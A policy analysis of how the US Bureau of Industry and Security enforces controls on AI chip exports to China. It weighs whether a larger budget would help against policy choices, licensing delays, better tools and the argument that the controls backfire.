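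There is also evidence against the idea. BIS pursued Exyte over ordinary parts such as flowmeters, although Exyte had reported itself, which saved agents much of the work. BIS also goes after smugglers, not only big manufacturers. According to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*, Peters told Congress in February 2026 about arrests and indictments in Texas and Florida over smuggled AI chips.

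The delay probably does more harm than the choice of cases. Nvidia releases faster chips every year or two, so a smuggled chip may do most of its useful work before a four-year case ends. A late penalty can still deter other sellers, but it can't undo AI training already done on the chip. In its FY2027 request, BIS said more staff would let it "strike earlier in the lifecycle of a violation", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report. Dunlap, the former head of BIS's Los Angeles field office, also expected faster investigations, according to Export Compliance Daily. Neither estimated how much time BIS would save.

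### How many AI chips reach China illegally?

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its range for 2024 is 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000.

The highest number in that range is more than ten times the lowest, so the median is only a rough estimate. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers rely on incomplete sources such as court cases, press reports and sellers' claims. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, several reports may describe the same chips, and successful smugglers leave little evidence.

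National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but many companies believed they could legally keep the chips in Southeast Asia and rent their computing power to Chinese customers. Estimates based on trade statistics will therefore be far too high if they count the whole rise in imports as smuggling.

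The Super Micro case offers a rough check on the 2025 study. If a server with eight advanced chips costs about $300,000, then $2.5 billion would buy around 8,300 servers, or about 67,000 chips. That is almost half the study's median for a whole year. If the allegations are true, the low end of the study's range looks much too low, unless the scheme ran for several years and mostly outside 2024.

The median isn't necessarily too low, because one group may have controlled a large part of the trade. The server price is also an assumption, and doubling it would halve the estimated number of chips.

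None of these figures measures the share of smuggled chips that BIS stops. Calculating that share would require a reliable total for smuggled chips and a count of the AI chips that agents seized or kept from leaving, but BIS's public seizure totals combine all kinds of goods. Appropriators can reasonably conclude that smuggling is a large problem, but they can't tell from these figures how much a given number of new agents would reduce it.

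### The remote-access rule: more work on a stopgap budget

On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent from data centers abroad. Previously, a company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often use them over the internet. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export.

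Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will give a company headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips among several buildings.

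Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer from another country who uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Being aware that such a use is highly probable counts as "knowing" about it.

#### The new tasks

National Law Review describes several duties that will create work for BIS:

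- BIS will review license applications for Malaysia and the four other newly covered countries one by one.
- Exporters that use the exclusion for buyers with American headquarters must report each month on who received the goods, how many and how powerful they are.
- Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days.
- Companies must file with BIS if they want to use an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.
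- The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and BIS staff will have to read the comments before they revise it.

The 90-day deadline could cause the first serious delay. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, so existing data centers need a license, not just a pending application, by February 17, 2027. BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025. At that speed, a data center that applies after December 17 will get its answer too late. A government shutdown could lengthen the wait, as the 43-day shutdown in late 2025 did. BIS could process these applications first or extend the deadline, but processing them first would delay other exporters.

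The rule also makes end-use checks harder. An officer who visits the Malaysian data center can count the servers but can't see who is using them over the internet. To find out, BIS needs customer contracts, ownership records and perhaps usage data, along with people who can tell whether the records are false. Of the five countries that now need licenses, only Singapore had an export control officer in mid-2025.

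#### Old rentals may become new cases

BIS also says that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies was already illegal, which surprised many of the companies involved. According to National Law Review, a 2023 rule banned exports of the chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads this to cover chips sent abroad for a Chinese customer to rent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the license requirement for these Chinese companies to November 17, 2023. If BIS applied its reading to every large rental since then, it could have three years of rentals to investigate. It probably won't try, because a company could argue that it relied on the published opinions about cloud computing, and it would be difficult to prove that the company broke the law willfully.

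BIS may have to defend the new restrictions in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress hadn't passed the bill when BIS issued the rule. A lawsuit would take time from government lawyers, who also handle penalty cases.

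#### What the rule saves

The rule relies largely on suppliers to check data centers' customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data center won't provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. That could save enforcement agents a lot of time, because they wouldn't have to prove what the supplier knew.

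The monthly reports could also help analysts who lack records of shipments between foreign countries, because they would list the quantities and destinations of some chips. But if the analysts keep working through spreadsheets by hand, they may not keep up with the reports.

BIS gained 52 enforcement positions between FY2024 and FY2026, but Congress approved the money for them ten months before the rule came out. It is too early to know whether the rule will overwhelm BIS. That will depend mostly on how many companies apply for licenses.

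Congress has also added to BIS's work with a 2025 law that requires it to report each year on certain license applications. In Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025), trade lawyer Racco predicts slower processing for the applications that go into the report. He calls the bureau "chronically understaffed" and thinks it could use the attention from Congress to ask for more money.

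### Is a lack of money really the cause?

Peters, one of the bureau's leaders, told Congress that his resources were "spread thin", and Kessler, another of its leaders, used almost the same words five months later. Both were asking for a larger budget, so their statements are weak evidence without figures to support them.

A comparison of FY2024 and FY2025 is more useful, because Export Enforcement's budget barely changed while its priorities did.

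| | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement's budget | $86 million | $87 million |
| End-use checks | more than 1,440 | 1,840 |
| Detained shipments | more than 700 | 705 |
| Seizures | more than 2,600 | 232 |
| Bans on exporting after a criminal conviction | 42 | 29 |

End-use checks rose by up to 28 percent with almost no additional money. Indictments also rose, from 112 in calendar year 2024 to 162 in 2025. So the budget doesn't set a fixed limit on what BIS can do, and leaders can get more of one kind of work by asking for it. *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*, a list of goals from the Biden years, had already called for more end-use checks and 15 percent more enforcement outcomes by September 2025.

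Other results didn't improve. The number of detained shipments stayed about the same, and BIS issued fewer export bans. Seizures fell so sharply that the drop probably reflects a change in how BIS counts them. Officers may also have done more checks by making each one shorter or by choosing companies that were easy to visit, so we can't tell from the totals whether staff became more productive or rushed.

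Contact with industry may have declined. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that the government has slowed its training and outreach while penalties rise, and Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) also finds that Commerce engages less with companies. Short staffing could be the cause, but so could a decision to punish more and advise less. BIS still answered 35,516 phone and email questions from exporters in FY2025, about 15 percent more than the year before.

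Less outreach could eventually mean more work for agents, because an exporter that doesn't understand the rules is more likely to break them by accident and less likely to report itself.

Budget limits most plausibly explain weak enforcement in investigations and at overseas posts, because that work requires trained staff and BIS has few of them. They are a less convincing explanation for problems in choosing which shipments to check and following up on those checks, where auditors found failures that better management could fix. BIS could provide much better evidence by publishing how many leads about AI chips it closes each year without investigating them, and how many of those it closes because no agent was available.

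## Would more money fix enforcement?

The case for a bigger budget is strongest if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has good leads and too few agents to follow them, as its leaders believe. Critics blame enforcement problems on the administration's policy choices, neglect of licensing, outdated tools or the chip controls themselves. More than one of these explanations can be right, but the critics would spend the requested $215 million increase very differently, and some wouldn't spend it at all.

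### More agents

In July 2026 Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his enforcement unit "should be orders of magnitude larger". Even a tenfold increase would mean about 3,000 positions, far more than the 669 requested, and about $1.2 billion a year at the current cost per position.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that lobbies for the increase, says the work needs people because smugglers often use shell companies and middlemen in countries whose authorities have little capacity to investigate. An American official may therefore have to investigate there in person. A summary of the hearing at which Kessler testified describes bipartisan concern about foreign threats and a focus on strengthening the bureau's enforcement.

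Some independent evidence also comes from GAO, whose review of firearms exports found that staffing gaps and limited training hampered Commerce's end-use checks. Commerce took over responsibility for many of those exports from the State Department in 2020, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) cites the transfer as one reason the bureau's workload has grown.

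#### How soon would new agents help?

New agents probably wouldn't finish many cases for several years. Export Enforcement gained 52 positions between FY2024 and FY2026, or about 26 a year. At that pace, adding 370 would take 14 years. BIS could presumably hire faster with a larger budget, but even at 100 hires a year, it would need until about 2030. Each new agent also needs vetting and training, and a case then takes four to five years.

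BIS has already begun hiring on a smaller scale after its FY2026 funding increase, particularly agents and overseas officers, according to Miller & Chevalier.

The funding increases of FY2022 and FY2023 are the closest thing to a test, but a poor one. Enforcement gained only 26 permanent staff from the Ukraine money, and the new supply-chain office took about half of the FY2023 increase. Agents who joined in 2023 would normally finish their first big cases in 2027 or 2028. No surge in results followed the increases. In FY2024 BIS seems to have done slightly fewer end-use checks than the year before, and penalties were very low.

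Penalties then jumped in 2025 on an almost unchanged budget, largely because of the case against Cadence, whose violations began ten years earlier. Neither the low year nor the high one is good evidence of how much an extra agent would improve enforcement.

#### A case that stalled with agents on it

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggests that a case can stall even when agents are working on it. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether the company had diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month.

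Late that summer Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler about the case. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report that cites unnamed sources, says that after the call BIS staff had to send their requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, and couldn't mention Megaspeed in outside communications. It adds that in late 2025 the Justice Department, which was working on a criminal case, asked BIS to pause. The sources said BIS had made no progress since then, although it had enough evidence to move forward.

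Meanwhile, Megaspeed seems to have kept getting chips. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding, based on Malaysian trade records, that the company imported at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia processors in November 2025. They were worth about $787 million, more than three times the bureau's annual budget.

BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Kessler told the agents to handle the case that way. Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and help stop illegal shipments, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The New York Times reported on Teter's contacts with the agents, but its reporting didn't establish that Nvidia improperly influenced the pause, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang*. Prosecutors can have good reasons to ask for a pause, since a civil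 case may reveal evidence to the targets of a criminal case.

More staff might not have prevented the pause. A scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive drew attention to the case. About two weeks later, on November 23, 2026, BIS finally put Megaspeed on the Entity List, with no new money in the meantime.

### Decisions that more money wouldn't change

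Many critics therefore think policy is the main obstacle. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in November 2026 that BIS "has failed to enforce the rules" (Freedom Bunker, *Revealed*, 2026). Some Republicans share part of this view. Senator Pete Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain why the Megaspeed listing took so long (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

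The gap in data center rules supports the critics. In the eighteen months before the administration replaced the AI Diffusion Rule, data centers multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. WilmerHale sees signs that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the new rule.

#### Licensed sales to China

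In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. In July it promised to license those sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to China's supply of rare earths, which go into magnets. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, according to Greenbot's *U.S. clears Nvidia to resume AI chip shipments to China*. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

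Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026 show how large these sales could have become. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and equivalent AMD chips to China, and BIS approved about 879,000. That is more than six times the median estimate of chips smuggled into China in all of 2024.

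Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months ending in October 2026 and has since halted all shipments, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. If each chip sold for $30,000 to $40,000, that revenue represents 60,000 to 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Even so, those three months of legal sales were worth almost as much as the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case.

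The government's statements about the H200 are hard to reconcile. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in December 2025 that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China*. An agent could spend years pursuing someone for smuggling a chip while the licensing office approves exports of thousands of the same chip.

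Almost a third of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had briefly listed the other three in February 2026, and it restored them to the list in June.

Nvidia also tried to loosen the conditions. In January 2026, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker, Teter told the officials drafting them that Trump "wants this to go fast". The draft required sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed to raise that threshold to the tens of thousands. BIS called such discussions routine and said four departments sign off on the final conditions.

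More checking might have helped with two other companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, called both fake, and New York Times reporters found empty offices at their addresses. It isn't clear whether BIS approved sales through them. BIS staff could catch this kind of problem by visiting the offices, but two visits wouldn't require 370 more people.

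#### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS suspended in November 2025, applies to a foreign company if listed parties together own at least half of it. In an example from the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the rule would cover an unlisted company owned 30 percent by one Entity List company and 20 percent by another. It wouldn't cover a company that a listed party controls only through other means, such as board seats.

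BIS was due to reinstate the Affiliates Rule on November 10, 2026, but extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, the date the US–China trade truce also expires. Under the truce, the United States suspends the rule and China suspends its restrictions on rare-earth exports (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). BIS hasn't repealed the rule, and Dechert expects it to return automatically unless the bureau acts again (*A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026).

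A bigger budget would make the rule more effective once it returned, because tracing ownership through several holding companies takes analysts a lot of time. More money wouldn't bring the rule back sooner, though. The suspension may have been justified, since American manufacturers need the minerals, but the administration gave up an enforcement tool to get them.

#### The Entity List

BIS added no companies to the Entity List for more than thirteen months, between October 9, 2025 and November 23, 2026. Miller & Chevalier found no additions in the first half of 2026, House members raised the halt at the July hearing, and Reuters reported in November that the previous additions dated from October 2025. In her July letter, posted on the Senate Banking Committee website, Warren asks why there had been only four additions in 2026. This seems to be a slip, because elsewhere in the letter she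 counts four Federal Register updates of any kind and no additions.

The bureau added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023. It counts 142 additions in 2025, all before the halt. The November 2026 rule added Megaspeed and six companies linked to it.

A shortage of staff probably doesn't explain the gap. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, including the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. If the report is right, officials had already done much of the work on those companies and someone above them decided to wait.

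Even the Megaspeed listing was disputed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, said it would have essentially no effect on the company's access to Nvidia chips, most of which come from Taiwan. BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods dependent on American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

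#### The administration's reply

The administration argues that it has become stricter with the companies that matter most. In its annual report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it granted 16 new licenses for Entity List companies from April through December 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under Biden. That is about five per quarter, down from about 130. BIS also began requiring licenses for chipmaking equipment going to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China.

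This is a real change, but the count ends in December 2025, so it misses nearly all the H200 approvals. It is also easier to be strict with listed companies if the list isn't growing.

Commerce defends the H200 approvals by pointing to the January 2026 rule, which it says added significant national security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips companies requested, and Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. Trump says the sales keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

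The stricter policy that critics want may also require the larger budget, because it would create more work for the enforcement unit, at least at first. Ending H200 sales would send some buyers to smugglers, and agents would still have to catch companies that ignore a new listing or hide who owns them.

### Licensing and guidance

Exporters complain that BIS punishes violations but neglects the staff who decide licenses and explain the rules. In a survey for the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30 percent of respondents said BIS follows its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for other export-control agencies. Some applications had been pending for one to two years, and 56 percent of the companies said comparable licenses used to take one to three months.

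A wait that long is hard to reconcile with the 90-day limit, because BIS can stop the clock in only a few situations, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

The companies in the survey do business with China, so some of the slow reviews may be deliberate and justified. Slow reviews are harder to justify for sales to allies. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) cites industry data showing that licenses for chip exports to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025.

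Most of the slowdown came before the Trump administration took office. According to BIS's reports, the average processing time for all licenses rose from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024, then to 62 in 2025. In 2024 the budget was flat and BIS was expanding the chip rules. Staff losses in 2025 can't have caused the 2024 increase, though they may have kept BIS from reversing it.

The 2025 average may also understate how long exporters wait, because it presumably counts only applications that BIS has finished. An application that sits untouched for two years doesn't raise the average until BIS decides it.

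Staff turnover at BIS is harder to measure. The roughly 20 percent loss that Warren cites covers the whole Commerce Department, and GAO's last detailed count of BIS vacancies predates the departures.

#### Could better guidance prevent violations?

Two of BIS's recent big cases suggest that more money could fix enforcement. Applied Materials' compliance staff used a test from import law to decide whether machines finished in South Korea still counted as American, although the export rules contain no such test. Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with a rule BIS had added in 2020. Together, the companies paid about $288 million for exports that a clear answer from BIS beforehand might have prevented.

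However, Applied Materials had a strong reason to prefer the convenient answer, because it moved the work to South Korea to keep the business of a customer on the Entity List. Guidance also does not stop smugglers, who already know they are breaking the law.

BIS may not have to choose between better guidance and more agents. Powers and colleagues propose steps to keep compliance manageable for companies while BIS concentrates on enforcement. Adding licensing staff would also be cheap. Fifty more licensing officers would cost $17 million a year, or 8 percent of the requested increase, based on Export Administration's average cost of about $340,000 per position in FY2024.

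Those officers would speed up licensing only if applications are waiting for an officer rather than for Kessler's own review. The administration also says it has ended the "rubber-stamping" of applications, so it may consider slower approval an improvement.

H.R. 8289, a House bill, could help settle whether more money would fix enforcement. According to Congress Docket, it would require reports on how many applications have been pending for 90 days or more and on the reasons, such as a referral to another agency or an administrative backlog.

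### Better tools

Focus Technica's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say* reports a 2022 estimate by CSIS researchers that modern data systems could make BIS's existing analysts 5 to 10 times as productive. For example, software could alert BIS when a Russian company buys a foreign firm that already has a license. The researchers interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former BIS officials.

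Gregory Allen, one of the researchers, estimated the cost at about $45 million a year, including extra staff to use the systems. That is about a fifth of the increase requested for FY2027. Alan Estevez, who led BIS at the time, agreed that it needed more money for technology.

The productivity figure is a forecast, and nobody has tested it at BIS. Faster analysts would also produce more leads. The software would help agents choose the best leads, but agents would still have to investigate them.

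#### Chips that report their location

The proposed Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to be able to locate their chips. One way is for a server at a known location to exchange signed messages with the chip and time the replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's secret key. BIS could then confirm that servers were still in Malaysia without sending an officer.

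According to former staffers who spoke to Semafor, Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that the requirement would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to fool. Its lobbyists also warned of new security holes. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but the security concern is reasonable because any system that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe. Nvidia's public argument against "kill switches" is less relevant, since a chip can report its location without letting anyone turn it off.

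Even with location checks, enforcement agents would still have to investigate. A Chinese company can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia, and a chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may be switched off or broken.

#### Rewards, penalties and deadlines

Most of the proposed tools need a new law, and any bill that Congress doesn't enact by January 3, 2027 will expire.

| Tool | Status | Cost |
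|---|---|---|
| Data systems | BIS can buy them if Congress provides the money | About $45 million a year, in the 2022 estimate |
| Location checks | Proposed in the Chip Security Act | Unknown; chipmakers would pay for much of it |
| Whistleblower rewards | Proposed in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from April 2025 | Fines pay for the rewards, but BIS needs staff to read the tips |
| Higher maximum penalties | Peters, the head of Export Enforcement, has asked Congress for them | Almost nothing for BIS |
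| Longer limitation period | Needs a change in the law | Little directly, though BIS would have more old cases to work on |

Higher penalties deter only people who might get caught and can pay. Suppose a smuggler expects to make $50 million on $100 million worth of servers. The current maximum civil penalty for that sale, $200 million, outweighs the profit if the chance of having to pay it is above 25 percent. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 12.5 percent, which would matter to a large company but not to a front company that has no money.

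A longer limitation period would help a small staff more directly. In 2024 Congress extended the period for sanctions violations from five years to ten, but it left export-control violations at five. With ten years, an agent who learns of a diversion two years after it happens would have eight years left to file the case instead of three. But BIS might then take longer to finish cases, and a penalty nine years after a shipment of AI chips does little for national security.

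### Do the chip controls backfire?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the controls themselves have failed. In May 2025 he said they had driven Chinese companies to domestic suppliers and led Beijing to invest aggressively in a supply chain that doesn't depend on foreign manufacturers, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent at the start of Biden's term to 50 percent.

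Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure* reports that business figures close to Trump, including Huang, think the United States should sell China high-end chips to weaken its incentive to make its own. CBS News' *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light* reports that technology executives have also warned that controls could push other countries toward Chinese AI. If they are right, stricter enforcement would speed up the Chinese advances it is supposed to prevent, and the extra $215 million would do harm.

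John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, disagrees. In December 2025 he wrote that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected its next chip to be worse because Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. If he is right, Huawei's progress is a reason to improve enforcement.

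Moolenaar also thinks China is far behind in volume. In July 2025, he said the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would produce only 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy over 14 million AI processors (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*). The Chinese figure assumes SMIC's output stayed the same as in 2024, so it could be too low.

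Nvidia's falling market share is weak evidence that the controls failed, because a ban on sales is supposed to reduce sales. The important figure is how much computing power China has from all sources, including its own factories, licensed imports, smuggling and rented data centers. The requests to ship 3.4 million chips in about six months suggest that Chinese buyers still can't get enough good ones at home. (Companies may have asked for more than they expected to sell, though.)

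Huang could still be right that the controls might strengthen China's chip industry in the long run, even if they slow it for several years. But selling chips to China now may not remove its incentive to build that industry. Zhang Guobin, the founder of a Chinese electronics website, said in July 2025 that Chinese firms would keep developing their own chips because American policy changes so abruptly.

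Even a policy of selling to China needs some enforcement. If H200 chips keep China dependent on American technology, smuggled ones presumably do too, but smugglers don't follow license conditions or pay the government its 25 percent cut. Someone who believes the controls backfire has a better reason to repeal some of them than to leave the rest unenforced.

### What evidence would settle the argument?

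The most useful evidence would be a list of the bureau's stalled AI-chip cases and license applications, with the reason each one stalled. If most of the cases are waiting for an agent, an analyst or an engineer, more enforcement staff would help. Hiring agents wouldn't speed up cases that are waiting for a senior official's approval or the end of a trade negotiation. A large backlog of applications waiting for licensing officers would support the exporters' position. Better tools would help most if cases fail because nobody can find the chips, and longer deadlines would help most if cases fail because the five-year deadline passes.

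That list wouldn't show whether the controls backfire. If Huang is right, Chinese companies should order more domestic chips when they can't buy American ones. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s offers a small test, because orders for Huawei's chips should rise if he is right. Any effect on China's factories would take years to appear.

If the Affiliates Rule returns after January 10, 2027, while BIS is still working with FY2026 money, it could provide an earlier test of whether staff or policy is limiting enforcement. If agents quickly open and finish cases against subsidiaries that the old rules didn't cover, the suspension was holding them back. If they don't get to the new leads, BIS needs more people.
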